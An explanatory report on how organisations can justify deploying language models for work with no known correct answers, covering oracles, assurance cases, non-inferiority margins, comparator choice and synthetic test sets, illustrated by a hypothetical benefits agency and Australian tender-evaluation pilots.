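# Justifying the deployment of language models in domains with no ground truth yet

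## Why some deployments have no correct answers to test against

An organisation that uses a language model to summarise records, answer customers or draft decisions (the deployer) has to be able to justify doing so to its own board, to a regulator or to the people whose cases the model will affect. The usual justification is a test that runs the model on cases with known answers and counts how often it is right. For a new kind of work there may be no known answers, either because nobody has paid for them yet or because no amount of money would produce them. The deployer may still have good grounds for going ahead, or for refusing to, but it has to find them in other kinds of evidence.

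### What an accuracy test needs

Ground truth is the correct answer for a case, established independently of the model under test. A label is a recorded judgement of what that answer is, or of whether an output is acceptable, and it may be wrong. For example, when a clerk notes the day a payment left an account, the note is a label and the actual day is ground truth. People often blur this distinction. ISO/IEC's *Artificial intelligence concepts and terminology* (2022), an international standard, uses "ground truth" for what is called a label here. It defines the term as the value of the target variable for an item of labelled data, and notes that the term does not imply a match with the real-world value.

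A benchmark is a fixed set of labelled test inputs and a rule for scoring. Suppose a firm wants a model to sort emails into complaints and everything else. Staff label 200 emails, the model agrees with them on 180, and the firm reports an accuracy of 90%. Now suppose the staff mislabelled 20 of the 200. If those are the 20 emails on which the model and staff disagreed, the model was right every time. If the model and staff agreed on all 20, the model was right 160 times, or 80%. With 20 wrong labels, a score of 90% is therefore compatible with a true accuracy anywhere from 80% to 100%. Without any labels, the firm can't calculate an accuracy score at all.

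Even with good labels, a benchmark may not measure the ability it is meant to test. Stanford AIMS Lab's *Validity* describes a coding benchmark with very stable scores whose questions came from a popular tutorial site. If the top-scoring models had trained on that site, their scores would reflect memory and would not show that they can code. Official guidance on this kind of testing is recent and offers limited help with new tasks. In a notice titled *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*, NIST, the US standards agency, invited comments until 31 March 2026 on a first public draft, *Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations of Language Models*. The best-practice document from NAAIMES (2026), an international network of government AI institutes, does not cover building one's own evaluations, which a deployer with a new task has to do.

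### The test oracle problem

Software engineers faced this problem long before language models. A test oracle is a procedure for telling a program's correct behaviour from incorrect behaviour, and the term dates from 1978. The difficulty of getting one is called the test oracle problem. Generating test inputs is comparatively easy to automate, but a person or a procedure still has to judge whether the outputs are correct.

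*The Oracle Problem in Software Testing*, a 2015 survey by Barr, Harman and colleagues, defines an ideal oracle, *G*, that always gives the right verdict. The survey calls *G* the ground truth and notes that nobody can know it except in the most trivial cases. The oracle a tester actually has, *D*, is sound if everything it accepts is right (*D(a)* implies *G(a)*) and complete if it accepts everything that is right (*G(a)* implies *D(a)*). In general, no practical oracle is both. For example, a check that accepts any draft benefit decision whose sums add up is complete, because every correct decision passes. It is not sound, because it also accepts decisions that add up but award money to someone who is not entitled to it. Most simple automatic checks on the output of language models are similar, in that they can catch some errors but an answer that passes may still be wrong.

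Some programs are inherently hard to test because nobody knows the correct output. Elaine Weyuker described them as programs "written in order to determine the answer in the first place"; if the answer were known, nobody would need the program. Barr and colleagues observe that when there is no adequate automatic oracle, meaning a procedure that checks whether output is correct, the last resort is a person with an informal sense of what the system should do. Of the 694 publications from 1978 to 2012 that they catalogued, 317 dealt with oracles built from formal specifications and only 56 with the lack of an automatic oracle. Deployers of language models usually face this less-studied problem, because nobody can write a formal specification of a good letter or a fair decision. They have to rely on people to judge the output, and human judgment has its own problems.

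### Four ways of lacking a correct answer

In the mildest case, experts could settle the answers but have not yet done so. In *Evaluating Large Language Model Raters for German Open-Response Clinical Questions* (2026), physicians judged whether models had answered clinical questions correctly. At one stage 2,770 answers had no settled verdict, and an additional physician rating settled 2,537 of them (91.6%). *MATRI* (2026), on an assistant for maternal health, shows a similar shortage of expert ratings at a smaller scale. All three experts rated only 18 of the 59 answers put to them, two rated 25, and one rated the other 16. Paying for more expert ratings would fix most of this problem, but it may not fix all of it, since 233 of the German answers stayed unsettled after the additional rating.

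In other deployments, the correct answer arrives late. If a radiologist or a tool misses a cancer on a mammogram, no one discovers the error until the disease becomes apparent. In *Is AI Ground Truth Really True?* (Lebovitz, Levina and Lifshitz-Assaf, 2021), a breast-imaging manager says that finding out whether a negative result was wrong takes at least a year. Spending more money can sometimes shorten the wait, as when a biopsy replaces a long follow-up. But waiting helps only if someone eventually learns the outcome. A patient who never returns may have recovered after a correct diagnosis, recovered despite a wrong one, or got worse and gone elsewhere.

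On other questions, competent experts differ because they hold different views of what a good answer is. In *Expert Evaluation and the Limits of Human Feedback*, Jafari, Rust and colleagues (2026) asked three certified psychiatrists to rate 360 model-written replies to invented messages about mental health. The psychiatrists trained together for 90 minutes and used the same written scales to score every reply on eight factors, including empathy and the likelihood of harm. The intraclass correlation, which is 1 when raters agree perfectly, ranged from 0.087 to 0.295 across the eight factors, and anything below 0.40 counts as poor agreement. Replies about suicide and self-harm drew some of the most disagreement, and replies about attention-deficit disorder drew the least.

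Agreement was worst on the scale for boundaries, which measures how clearly a reply states the limits of what a model can offer. One psychiatrist gave 332 of the 360 replies a 2 out of 5, including 163 of the 170 that a colleague gave a 4. Interviews showed that the first psychiatrist reserved high marks for replies that reminded users they were dealing with an AI and not a professional, while the colleague was satisfied if a reply suggested professional help and did not pose as therapy. Because both applied their standards consistently, adding more raters would measure the disagreement more precisely but not resolve it, and an average of 3 would represent neither psychiatrist's view.

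Three raters is a small sample, and Jafari and colleagues concede that longer training might have brought the raters' scores closer on the surface. Still, the interviews suggest a disagreement that more time and money won't resolve. The deployer, or whoever has authority over it, might resolve it by choosing a standard and publishing it. Experts can then label against that standard, leaving mostly the ordinary problem of paying for labels.

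Recorded labels tend to hide disagreement between raters. *Validating LLM-as-a-Judge Systems in the Absence of Gold Labels* (Guerdan, Barocas et al., 2025) separates three sources of variation between raters: genuine differences in how they read the task, lapses of attention, and forms that demand a single answer from a rater who thinks two are reasonable. A second look can correct the lapses, and a better form can remove the forced choice. The genuine differences remain, and the items that produce them may have no single correct label.

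Finally, a correct answer may exist, but the reviewer may not notice that the output is wrong. Biro and colleagues (2025) had primary-care physicians review AI-drafted replies to patients. According to PcMED Project's *Do Physicians Correctly Identify Errors in AI Generated Responses*, a summary of the study, the physicians missed on average two thirds of the erroneous drafts. The researchers could count the missed errors because they knew which drafts were wrong. In live use nobody knows this, and each missed error is recorded as an approval.

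Omissions are especially hard to catch, because the reviewer has to notice something that is not there. *For the record*, a review of tools that turn clinical conversations into notes, makes this point, but it also cites a study in which human review cut clinically significant errors in speech-recognition notes from 63.6% to 7.8%. Review can therefore work well on some outputs and badly on others, and a deployer cannot assume which is true of theirs. Waiting does not help unless the errors later surface in some other way. Spending more helps if it pays for a different kind of check, such as a reviewer who answers from the source documents before seeing the draft, but it helps much less if it only adds people who read the same draft in the same way.

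### Labels that left out how experts work

All the difficulties above can be present even when a tool scores well. In 2019 Lebovitz and colleagues spent eleven months observing a radiology department at a large US hospital while its managers, who were physicians, evaluated five AI tools for reading medical images. The developers had reported high accuracy against expert labels or clinical findings. For most of the tools, they used the AUC, the area under a curve that plots correct detections against false alarms; 0.5 is no better than guessing and 1 is perfect. A tool for estimating children's bone age had an AUC of 0.989. A mammogram tool had an AUC of 0.93, which was 0.11 higher than that of the radiologists it was compared with.

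The hospital then piloted the five tools on its own cases, using labels mostly from its own radiologists. All five disappointed, and one manager called the brain-tumour tool's outlines "atrocious".

To find the reason, the managers re-examined the labels. The experts who labelled cases for the mammogram tool had looked only at the current image, because the developers wanted them to work from the same material as the tool. Radiologists normally compare a mammogram with the patient's earlier ones, and the profession regards failure to do so as malpractice. The labels therefore recorded what experts conclude without their normal method. An ultrasound tool used two cropped images and did not use clinical facts that the managers thought essential.

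The hospital's own labels were not much more reliable. When the managers projected a brain-tumour label on a screen, they found patchy areas in it and described quite different ways they would have outlined the tumour. Several standards for the task were in use, and they gave different results. On bone age, one manager admitted, "I have no idea how good we [experts] are."

Three of the five tools still moved towards adoption without a satisfactory measurement of their accuracy. The chest X-ray tool would only reorder the queue, and radiologists would still read every image, so the managers could tolerate some false alarms. The argument for the brain-tumour tool was that almost anything would improve on the current way of measuring tumours. The two breast-imaging tools stalled because the managers could not identify a benefit to weigh against the added risk. The study covers one hospital and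 image classifiers from 2019, so it does not show how often language models fail. It is useful to deployers because it shows that managers who could no longer rely on accuracy figures considered what the tool would do in the workflow and how good the existing method was.

### The benefits example

The benefits example, a hypothetical case, combines these problems. A government agency is about to launch a new benefit, so it has no past decisions to draw on. It expects 40,000 claims a year and wants a language model to read each one and draft a decision, which a caseworker will check and sign. Claimants can appeal, and the results arrive about nine months after the decision.

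At a steady rate, the agency will decide about 30,000 claims (40,000 × 9/12) before the first appeal results come in. It can get some labels sooner by paying experienced caseworkers to decide a set of test claims. Where the new rules leave room for judgement, those caseworkers may disagree about what the rules mean, and the agency will have to choose an interpretation itself. A caseworker's signature on each draft is a limited safeguard, because the caseworker may well miss a fact that the model left out.

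Even when the appeals come, they will mostly reveal wrongful refusals, because people whom the agency wrongly paid have very little reason to appeal. The results may also describe a model that is no longer in use. *Constructing Safety Cases for AI Systems* (Lee, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) points out that outside suppliers can change a model without notice, and nine months is long enough for that to happen.

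### Claims, arguments and evidence

The agency has no accuracy figure to rely on, so it needs an assurance case, which is a written argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptable for a stated use in a stated setting. An assurance case about safety is usually called a safety case, and engineers in aviation, rail and nuclear power have long written them. Lee and colleagues describe the common structure. A claim is a statement that is either true or false. Evidence is an artefact that establishes facts, such as a set of test results. The argument is the reasoning that connects the evidence to the claim.

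Suppose the agency claims that the model's drafts state each claimant's income as it appears on the claim form. In this invented example, the evidence is a log in which two clerks compared 200 drafts with the claim forms and found 199 matches. The first step of the argument is that the form settles what the claimant declared, so comparing the two documents is enough. The second is that the 200 test forms resemble the forms real claimants will send. The second step is weaker. If staff typed the test forms neatly but claimants send photographs of handwritten forms, the claim could be false even though the log is accurate. A specific reason like this to doubt the argument is called a defeater. Writing the argument out helps readers look for defeaters, although critics of assurance cases doubt that authors look very hard for defeaters in their own arguments.

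The income claim has a ground truth, but the larger claim, that the agency may reasonably let caseworkers work from the model's drafts, does not. Breaking the larger claim into parts reveals several that somebody can check against a document or a calculation. Lee and colleagues observe that people tend to justify the remaining parts by arguing that the new system is no worse than an existing one, which often was never formally evaluated itself. Even that comparison takes some effort in the benefits example, because nobody has yet decided a claim under the scheme.

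## Deciding what must be shown, and compared with what

Before the agency in the benefits example tests its model, it has to decide what the model is for, which mistakes matter most, what the alternative to the model is, and how good is good enough. If it waits until the results are in, it can make almost any result look like a pass.

### The use, its limits and the serious errors

A claim about a model needs to state how the model will be used. "The model drafts decisions well" does not specify which decisions it drafts, from which documents, or what happens to the drafts. Lee and colleagues give the example of a system that is safe when it takes only text from internal sources and authorised employees use it. If someone feeds that system a scanned letter from outside, the evidence that it is safe no longer applies. In the benefits example, which is invented throughout, the agency limits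 the model to drafting decisions on new claims. The model has no part in appeals, it cannot send anything to a claimant, and no decision takes effect until a caseworker signs it.

The agency then has to define serious errors, because an overall accuracy figure gives a misspelt street name the same weight as a wrongful refusal. It decides that a draft contains a serious error if signing it would mean refusing an eligible claimant, paying someone who is not entitled, or setting the award more than 10% too high or too low.

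The agency also has to say where it will count serious errors, and it chooses to count them in the drafts, before the caseworker's check. Errors in signed decisions are closer to the harm that claimants suffer, but their number depends on how many bad drafts the caseworkers catch, which nobody knows yet. Counting errors in the drafts is more cautious because it gives the model no credit for a safeguard that may not work.

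### Absolute claims, comparative claims and limits

An absolute claim puts an upper limit on the share of outputs that contain serious errors. Boards and regulators usually want this kind of claim. An agency can support it only if someone can recognise the serious errors in a sample of outputs, which is often possible for some kinds of error. Even for a new benefit, a caseworker can check dates, income and sums against the claimant's documents. Where the rules leave room for judgement, the agency can only claim a low error rate under its own published reading of them.

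A comparative claim is a claim that the new process is no worse than the existing one. Lee and colleagues call this a marginal safety claim and recommend it when nobody can quantify absolute safety. Such a claim avoids the need for ground truth less often than it seems to. To show that the model makes no more serious errors than caseworkers do, somebody still has to recognise serious errors, in two sets of decisions instead of one. The deployer can avoid that work only by comparing something other than errors, such as how often two reviewers agree, but the comparison then supports only a claim about agreement.

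Bad labels can distort a comparison between a tool and a person. If the tool shares the labels' mistakes, it is marked correct on those cases, and a person who gets them right is marked wrong. In *Ground Truth Bias in AI-Assisted Medical Annotation* (2026), people graded 50 images for osteoarthritis with and without AI help. Against the original labels, the help appeared to produce a strong improvement. An expert panel later put 23 of the images in an ambiguous grade. The apparent gain was 7.7 percentage points on those 23 and only 2.5 points on the other 27. Against the panel's independent standard, the effect was smaller and less consistent.

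The deployer can also base its claim on limits to what the system may do. Lee and colleagues separate limits the deployer imposes from outside, such as blocking internet access, from limits that depend on the model's own behaviour, such as a trained tendency to refuse. An engineer can verify an outside limit without ground truth by inspecting the permissions and trying to get round them. A tendency to refuse is harder to establish because it takes testing, and the tests may miss the case that matters.

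Australia's Digital Transformation Agency (DTA) plans to limit what a model does when it helps rate suppliers who apply to join a government panel. According to Pollock (2025), in *DTA exploring AI use in tender evaluations*, the model will not mark applications as unsuccessful or judge value for money. A person will also score each application the model scores. If the two scores differ significantly, or the application is rated unacceptable, the agency will set the model's score aside and a second person will review the application.

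These limits prevent the model from rejecting an application on its own. They give much less protection when the first reviewer and the model both rate a weak application too highly, because no second reviewer then looks at it. The benefits agency has a similar gap, since a caseworker can sign a bad draft. Zhu (2025) notes in *Innovation in Automated and AI-Driven Decision Making*, a set of slides from the Australian science agency CSIRO, that when AI recommends and a human approves, it is unclear who has real control. Limits are still worth having because they reduce the number of harms the deployer must address with absolute or comparative evidence.

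### Choosing the comparator

The comparator is the existing way of doing the work. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026) asks evaluators to specify what that is, for instance people working without AI or with an older tool. It also warns that evaluators use "baseline" both for a control group and for an earlier measurement of the same people, which cannot replace a control group. If the benefits agency compared this year's model-assisted decisions with last year's decisions on an older benefit, it could not separate the model's effect from the effects of different rules and claimants.

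GovAI's *Assessing Risk Relative to Competitors*, which is about companies that develop the most capable models, lists other possible baselines, including the state of the world at an earlier date and the company's own previous model. A deployer who upgrades its model will be tempted to compare it with the previous one because it already has the data, but small losses can add up over successive upgrades. *Distinguishing Pre-AI and Post-AI Baselines in Marginal Risk Reporting* examines this problem for developers whose baseline already includes recent AI systems, and *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026) compares it to boiling a frog, since total risk can rise without anyone detecting it.

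The same arithmetic applies to a deployer. Suppose the agency accepts each new version if its serious error rate is at most half a percentage point higher than the previous version's. Three upgrades could then raise the rate from 0.5% to 2%, even though each one passed. To prevent this, the agency can keep the test claims and the original comparator's results on them, and measure every later version against those results.

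A fair comparator is also what would really happen if the deployer did not use the model. If the alternative to a model-assisted decision next week is a caseworker's decision in six months, comparing only error rates leaves out the harm of waiting. Conversely, a deployer can make its model look good by choosing a comparator nobody would have used, such as an untrained temp.

### How much worse is acceptable

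Finding no significant difference between the model and the comparator does not show that the two are equally good, though people often conclude this from an ordinary significance test. Suppose reviewers find three serious errors in 100 model-assisted decisions and two in 100 ordinary ones. The difference is far from significant, but the 95% interval runs from the model being about 3 percentage points better to 5 points worse. With so few cases, the test would probably have missed a real and harmful difference.

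A non-inferiority test starts from the opposite presumption. The deployer fixes a margin, *δ*, for how much worse the new process may be. If *d* is the new error rate minus the comparator's, the presumption is that *d* is at least *δ*, and the new process passes only if the upper confidence bound on *d* is below *δ*. *Beyond Point Estimates* (2026) sets out the same rule for scores where higher is better, so the lower bound on the difference has to be above −*δ*. A small study gives a wide interval and tends to fail, which puts the burden of proof on whoever wants to make the change.

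*Humans vs. Machines* (2026) applies the method to software reverse engineering, which means figuring out what a program does without its source code. The researchers tested whether they could rule out that an AI agent was more than one point worse than the best human group on a scale of understanding. Much of the margin's value is that anyone can read it and object to it.

The mathematics does not determine the margin, but one approach is to base it on how much experts differ from each other. *Honest and Reliable Evaluation and Expert Equivalence Testing* (2025), on detecting seizures in newborns, treats each human rater in turn as the reference, measures how far the other raters and the AI depart from it, and sets the margin from the differences between the human raters. Experts who disagree widely would make the margin very generous to the AI, and the method partly guards against this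 by using the smallest of the bounds it calculates. *SIFTING* (2026), on a system that reads tumour stages from lung cancer reports, replaces a randomly chosen human reader with the model in each of 5,000 resamples, then tests whether agreement on the panel stays within a margin of 0.5%.

A margin based on expert disagreement shows what is normal among experts, which may still be too harmful. To judge the harm, the deployer has to convert the margin into the number of people affected. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (2024) argues for stating added risk in absolute terms, because the same percentage rise means many more deaths for a common cause, such as heart attacks, than for a rare one, such as shark attacks. In the benefits example, a margin of half a percentage point allows 200 more serious errors a year among 40,000 claims, and the people who approve the margin should see that number.

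Those people should be the ones who will answer for the harm, and should not include the supplier or the team whose project depends on a pass. The law sets some of the limits, so they may have less freedom than they expect. They should write down their choice, with their reasons and a date, before testing starts. If they change it later, they should record why and test again on new cases. Ben Bildstein, a former DTA adviser, told other agencies to "be really clear what good looks like and what is good enough."

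### The CSIRO pattern for marginal risk

In January 2026, Lee and colleagues at CSIRO published a reusable pattern for claiming, without ground truth, that a new process is at least as safe as the old one. The pattern defines marginal risk as the risk of the new process minus the risk of the old. Risk here covers several separate quantities, including reliability, fairness, privacy and cost. Nobody can measure most of these directly, so the deployer measures proxies for them, then tests whether the difference, Δ, is no greater than a margin, δ, at a stated level of confidence.

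The proxies come in three families, which *MARIA* (Chen, Ma and colleagues, 2025) describes in more detail. Predictability covers how much the output varies when the deployer repeats an input or rewords it without changing its meaning. Capability covers benchmark scores, agreement with human reviewers, speed and cost. Interaction dominance covers games between the two systems, such as a contest in which each tries to change the other's stated belief. One system counts as better overall only if it is no worse on any chosen dimension and better on at least one. Otherwise, the evaluator should report that the two are not comparable.

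All three can be informative, but none measures error. A model can be perfectly predictable and still misread the same rule every time. A high benchmark score may have little to do with a new task, and it is hard to see what the benefits agency would learn about its drafts from a win in a persuasion game. Chen and colleagues explicitly assume that the existing human process carries a tolerable level of risk, that the model has not learned from past cases in a way that copies old mistakes, and that it brings no new kind of risk large enough to overwhelm the safeguards.

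Lee and colleagues apply the pattern to a pilot system for evaluating government tenders. Normally, two people independently score each supplier's bid against set criteria and settle their differences by discussion or with a third person. In the pilot, OpenAI's GPT-4o replaced one of the two scorers and received the bid, the policy documents and the scoring rubrics. The team did not train it on past decisions, because that would have inflated its agreement with human reviewers.

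Lee and colleagues tested the claim that the new process is at least as safe, fair and reliable as the old. They used historical scoring rubrics to prepare 200 synthetic tenders. A pair of people and a pair made up of one person and the model assessed the tenders under the same protocol. Inconsistency averaged 3.0% for the two people and 2.8% for the person and the model, a difference of minus 0.2 points. The threshold was 5%. Lee and colleagues conclude with 95% confidence that the result was below the threshold. They also conclude that the agency can safely adopt the system alongside human review or as a partial replacement for it, and that it should keep monitoring agreement and fairness.

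### What the tender figures support

The case study is useful because it gives a full argument with numbers, which few publications on this subject do. But the numbers support a much narrower conclusion than Lee and colleagues draw.

The 5% threshold is defined as a limit on Δ, the difference between the two processes, but the reported Δ of 2.8% is the new process's own inconsistency rate. The actual difference was minus 0.2 percentage points. This error makes the test stricter, since a rate is never smaller than its excess over another rate, but it also turns a comparison with the human pair into an absolute limit on the new process's rate. It is doubtful that the results show the rate is below that limit. If six of 200 tenders were inconsistent, or 3%, an exact calculation puts the one-sided 95% upper bound at about 5.8%, above the threshold.

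For the intended comparison, if we treat the two rates as independent proportions of 200, the 95% interval for the difference runs from about minus 3.5 to plus 3.1 points. The upper end is below 5, so the new process passes. A paired analysis would be more appropriate because both pairs assessed the same tenders, and it might give a narrower interval. But it would need the results for each tender, which Lee and colleagues do not give.

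However, a margin of 5 percentage points on a base of 3% would let inconsistency rise to 8%, or from six tenders in 200 to 16. The case study gives no reason for accepting that increase, and the same data would fail with a margin of 1 point.

It is also unclear what the percentages measure. Lee and colleagues do not define inconsistency, and 2.8% of 200 tenders is 5.6, so the figure can't be a simple count of tenders. It may be an average over several scoring criteria, repeated runs or pairs of reviewers. With five criteria, for example, 28 of 1,000 pairs of scores would be inconsistent. Or it may be the average gap between two scores as a share of the scale, which is not a rate of disagreement and could hide a few very large gaps. Each reading implies a different interval. In the five-criteria case, it would be wrong to treat the 1,000 pairs as independent observations, because a confusing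 tender is likely to produce inconsistent scores on several criteria.

The definition matters a great deal, as a similar trial at the DTA shows. iTnews' *DTA trials AI to assist Digital Marketplace application reviews* describes a test on 268 real past applications in which reviewers rated a supplier's case study from one to five. Two people agreed to within one point 81% of the time, and a person and the model did so 84% of the time. The average gap was 0.92 points between two people and 0.76 between a person and the model. Two human reviewers therefore disagreed on 19% of real applications by the DTA's measure, compared with 3% of synthetic tenders by Lee and colleagues' measure. The DTA planned to repeat the test on 6,448 applications and, according to a DTA statement reproduced by ANU Cybernetics, to introduce AI-assisted evaluation in February 2026.

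The deeper problem is that reviewers can agree and both be wrong. On a pass-or-fail decision with a right answer, exactly one of two reviewers is wrong whenever they disagree, so a disagreement rate of 2.8% means their two error rates add up to at least 2.8%. The total could be much higher, because both may be wrong together on the other 97.2% of cases. *Can We Trust This Evaluation?* (2026), a study of panels of models that grade other models' work, finds errors even where the panel strongly agrees.

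A reviewer can also raise its agreement with others by keeping its scores near the middle. Suppose human reviewers give a group of applications a 2, a 3 or a 4, each equally often and independently of one another. Two people will be within one point of each other 78% of the time, with an average gap of 0.89. A model that gives every application a 3 will be within one point of a person every time, with an average gap of 0.67. By both measures, the model agrees with people more closely than they agree with each other, even though it has not assessed anything. This does not show that the DTA's model behaved that way. The DTA also measured correlation, which would expose such a model, but iTnews gives no figure for it.

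A model does not reliably do well even on agreement. Chen and colleagues studied a case much like the tender pilot, in which a model replaced one of two human reviewers, and found that the model and a person generally agreed less than two people did. They also saw mild shifts in scoring that might favour large vendors. Lee and colleagues say they measured fairness and the quality of the reviewers' justifications, but the case study gives figures only for inconsistency. Based on those figures, replacing one reviewer probably did not raise inconsistency by more than about 3 points on 200 synthetic tenders. They do not establish that the process is as safe or as fair as before.

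### When nobody has validated the comparator

All of this assumes that matching the human process is worth something. Lee and colleagues reviewed 112 studies on safety cases and found that comparative claims often omit what assurance the baseline itself has. In their case study, they treat the human process as an accepted standard because procurement policy already accepts it. That policy is a reason to regard the process as legitimate, but it doesn't show how often reviewers choose the wrong supplier.

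Chen and colleagues observe that organisations usually accept existing processes because no major failure has come to light or because nothing better is available. They add that some organisations resist tracking how well their reviewers perform, and Zhu's slides list resistance from stakeholders among the obstacles to evaluation. The comparison may therefore be unwelcome, since it can reveal that the people doing the work were never very good. In the hospital that Lebovitz and colleagues studied, evaluating the AI tools led managers to discover how little they knew about their radiologists' accuracy.

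Relying on an unvalidated comparator can still be reasonable. Someone has to decide the claims or score the tenders, and refusing a model because the human process is unmeasured leaves that process in place. If the new process is no worse, the people affected lose nothing by the change. This argument supports the change but doesn't show that either process is acceptable, and it is weaker if the model lets the organisation handle many more cases. It also depends on the comparison covering the harms that matter, which an agreement rate does not.

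A deployer in this position can limit its claim to what it has compared, writing "no more inconsistent than two reviewers" instead of "safe". It can also measure the comparator, at least on the parts of the work that someone can check against documents. Chen and colleagues suggest saving scarce checks for critical or high-risk cases when the human and the model disagree, and Zhu likewise proposes selective human audits. This uses few checks, but checking only disagreements will never reveal the errors that the human and the model share, so some of the checks should go to a random sample of cases on which they agreed.

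### Thresholds for the benefits example

The benefits agency combines the three kinds of claim. As before, it uses the model only for new benefit claims, the model sends nothing, and a caseworker signs every decision. For the absolute claim, the agency sets a target of serious errors in no more than 0.5% of drafts and treats 2% as intolerable. At 40,000 benefit claims a year, that is 200 drafts with serious errors at the target and 800 at the intolerable rate. These figures are invented, and a real agency would have to justify its own by considering how a wrongful refusal affects a claimant and how quickly someone would correct it.

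The comparator for the comparative claim is two caseworkers deciding each claim independently, as the agency would have them do without a model. A single caseworker would be cheaper to test and probably easier to beat, but the agency would not rely on one. Since nobody has yet decided a claim under the scheme, the agency has to stage the comparison. Pairs of trained caseworkers decide a set of test claims without seeing the model's drafts or each other's answers, then resolve their differences as they would in real work. Other caseworkers decide the same claims from the model's drafts. Reviewers check both sets of decisions for serious errors without knowing which process produced each decision.

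The official responsible for the benefit signs these choices before the first test, after hearing from caseworkers and from groups that represent claimants. If the evidence shows that the rate of serious errors in the drafts is at or below 0.5%, the agency has met its target. If the rate is above 2%, the agency does not deploy, however badly the caseworkers do. Between those rates, the agency decides by comparing the new process with pairs of caseworkers. The 2% limit also restricts how much worse the new process can be. If the pairs make serious errors on 1.5% of claims, it can be at most half a percentage point worse. If the pairs themselves turn out to be above 2%, being no worse than them would not justify deployment, and the agency would have to repair its rules or its training before it could defend either way of deciding claims.

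## Building test inputs: written, generated and replayed

The benefits agency now has thresholds and a comparator, but it has no claims to test with. Experts can write some, a model can generate more, and the agency may be able to replay old ones, which means giving the model being tested inputs recorded from real use to see what it would have answered. Each source leaves something out, so most deployers need more than one.

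Even organisations whose systems already have users run short of test inputs. In 2025 the AI Verify Foundation, a non-profit subsidiary of Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority, ran the Global AI Assurance Pilot, which paired 17 organisations that had built or deployed language-model applications with 16 specialist testing firms. Sixteen of the applications were already live, some for a limited group of users, yet relevant test data was hard to find or generate in 13 of the 17 cases. No other difficulty affected more than five cases. Ten of the tests used simulation, in which testers imagine unusual situations and generate inputs for them, while only five used standard benchmarks.

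Most of the testers ran a few hundred cases. That is enough to find common faults, but if a model makes a serious error on 0.5% of cases, a test of 200 has a 37% chance of containing no such error. It takes about 92,000 prompts to have 99.99% confidence of catching a failure that occurs on 0.01% of them. In a guest article in the foundation's report, the co-founder of a testing firm estimates about 10,000, which is much too low, since that many prompts give only a 63% chance of seeing the failure even once. Few deployers can run 92,000 prompts for every risk, so they have to choose their cases carefully.

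### From a list of attributes to a test set

A synthetic test case is an input that people write or a model generates, rather than one taken from real use. The first step in building a set is to list how real cases differ. In the invented benefits example, the claimant's source of income, household and distance from the income limit can all change the correct decision. Bad handwriting, a missing comma or an apologetic tone should not change it. The agency should list these two kinds of attribute separately, because the model should respond to the first kind and ignore the second.

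*CoEval* (Apartsin and Aperstein, 2026), an open-source framework from June 2026, automates this step by having a model draw up both lists from a one-line description of the task. For questions about drug interactions, the model proposed four levels of severity, two mechanisms and four kinds of patient, which makes 32 combinations. The software then spreads a test budget of *N* items across the |*S*| combinations, so that each gets at least ⌊*N*/|*S*|⌋ items (the division rounded down). Here, a budget of 40 guarantees one item for each combination.

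The same arithmetic limits how many attributes and values the list can include. Suppose the agency chooses four sources of income, three types of household, three positions relative to the income limit and three states of the paperwork. That makes 108 combinations, and 600 claims are enough to test each at least five times. Two more attributes with three values apiece would make 972 combinations, too many for 600 claims to cover even once each. The agency therefore has to decide which few attributes it most needs to test together, and vary the rest at random.

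Experts then write seed cases, which are complete examples that later variations start from. It helps to work backwards. A caseworker settles the facts of a household, works out the decision under the agency's published reading of the rules, and only then fills in the form and supporting documents, so the case comes with a label. Since the caseworker may have made a mistake, a colleague should decide the same claim without seeing the intended answer.

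Bean, Payne and colleagues (2026), in *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public*, prepared their cases in much this way. Three doctors drafted ten everyday medical situations and revised them until they all agreed on what the patient should do. Four other doctors, who did not know the intended answers, listed the conditions they would consider, and in every case their lists included the intended one. The doctors also added irrelevant details, because real patients' situations include them too. Requiring agreement leaves only clear cases. The agency should therefore keep the claims on which its caseworkers disagree and report them separately, since real claimants will send some like them.

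A model can produce variations on the seed cases with little effort. In the Singapore pilot, testers of a Changi Airport chatbot worked with airport staff to define types of user, then had a model generate many questions that each type might ask. Another firm took 100 ordinary queries to an anti-money-laundering assistant and introduced missing values, wrong numbers and logical errors. At a Singapore medical school, students practise on a voicebot that plays a patient. The AI Verify Foundation's *MBBS Clinical Chatbot (Voicebot)* describes how testers asked the voicebot the same 29 clinical questions in warm, neutral and curt voices, then repeated the exercise in a second language. The simulated patient behaved the same however rudely the testers spoke to it, which could teach students to expect the same of real patients.

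Rewordings can also expose an error when nobody knows the right answer. If two questions mean the same thing and the answers are incompatible, at least one answer is wrong. The AI Verify Foundation's *CityInsights* describes a property company's internal chatbot that answered "unknown" to some versions of questions whose answers were in the database. The chatbot also put the average time left on one property's leases at 0.02 years in one reply and 0.0177 in another, though those could be the same figure, rounded differently.

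Somebody then has to filter the results, because models generate cases that look plausible but make no sense. Apartsin and Aperstein present one of CoEval's drug-interaction items as an example of how realistic the items are, but it describes a pregnant woman who is taking oral contraceptives. The software had to combine "pregnancy" with a certain type of interaction, and the teacher model chose a pair of drugs that matched the interaction type but made no sense for a pregnant patient. A clinician would reject the item in seconds. In the benefits example, caseworkers would remove claims that could not arise, near-duplicates, and claims whose intended answer is wrong. They should not remove claims merely because the model handles them easily, since that would understate its performance, just as removing the hard ones would overstate it.

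The last step is to compare the test set with real cases. CoEval produces a report that counts the items in each combination of listed attributes, so it cannot reveal an attribute that nobody thought to list. To find such gaps, the agency can have caseworkers sort 100 claims for an older benefit into the 108 combinations and set aside any that fit badly. If a relative filled in the form for the claimant in 12 of the 100, and no test claim is like that, the agency has found a gap in the test set.

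The agency also needs real cases to interpret the score. A test set built this way deliberately overrepresents unusual cases, so its overall error rate is not an estimate of the error rate in use. Suppose 200 of the agency's 600 test claims are close to the income limit. Reviewers find serious errors in six of those drafts (3%) and in two of the other 400 (0.5%), which is 1.3% overall. If one real claim in ten is close to the limit, the expected rate is 0.75% (0.1 × 3% + 0.9 × 0.5%). If four in ten are, it is 1.5%. The agency can't choose between these figures until it knows roughly what share of real claims are close to the limit, and both figures are rough because they are based on only eight errors.

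### Ranking models with generated tests

CoEval uses a pool of models to write a test, answer it and score the answers, with no human labeling. The models take turns as teacher, student and judge. In response to four successive prompts, the teacher lists the attributes that change the answer, lists those that change only the wording, writes a scoring guide, and writes an item with a reference answer for each chosen combination of attributes.

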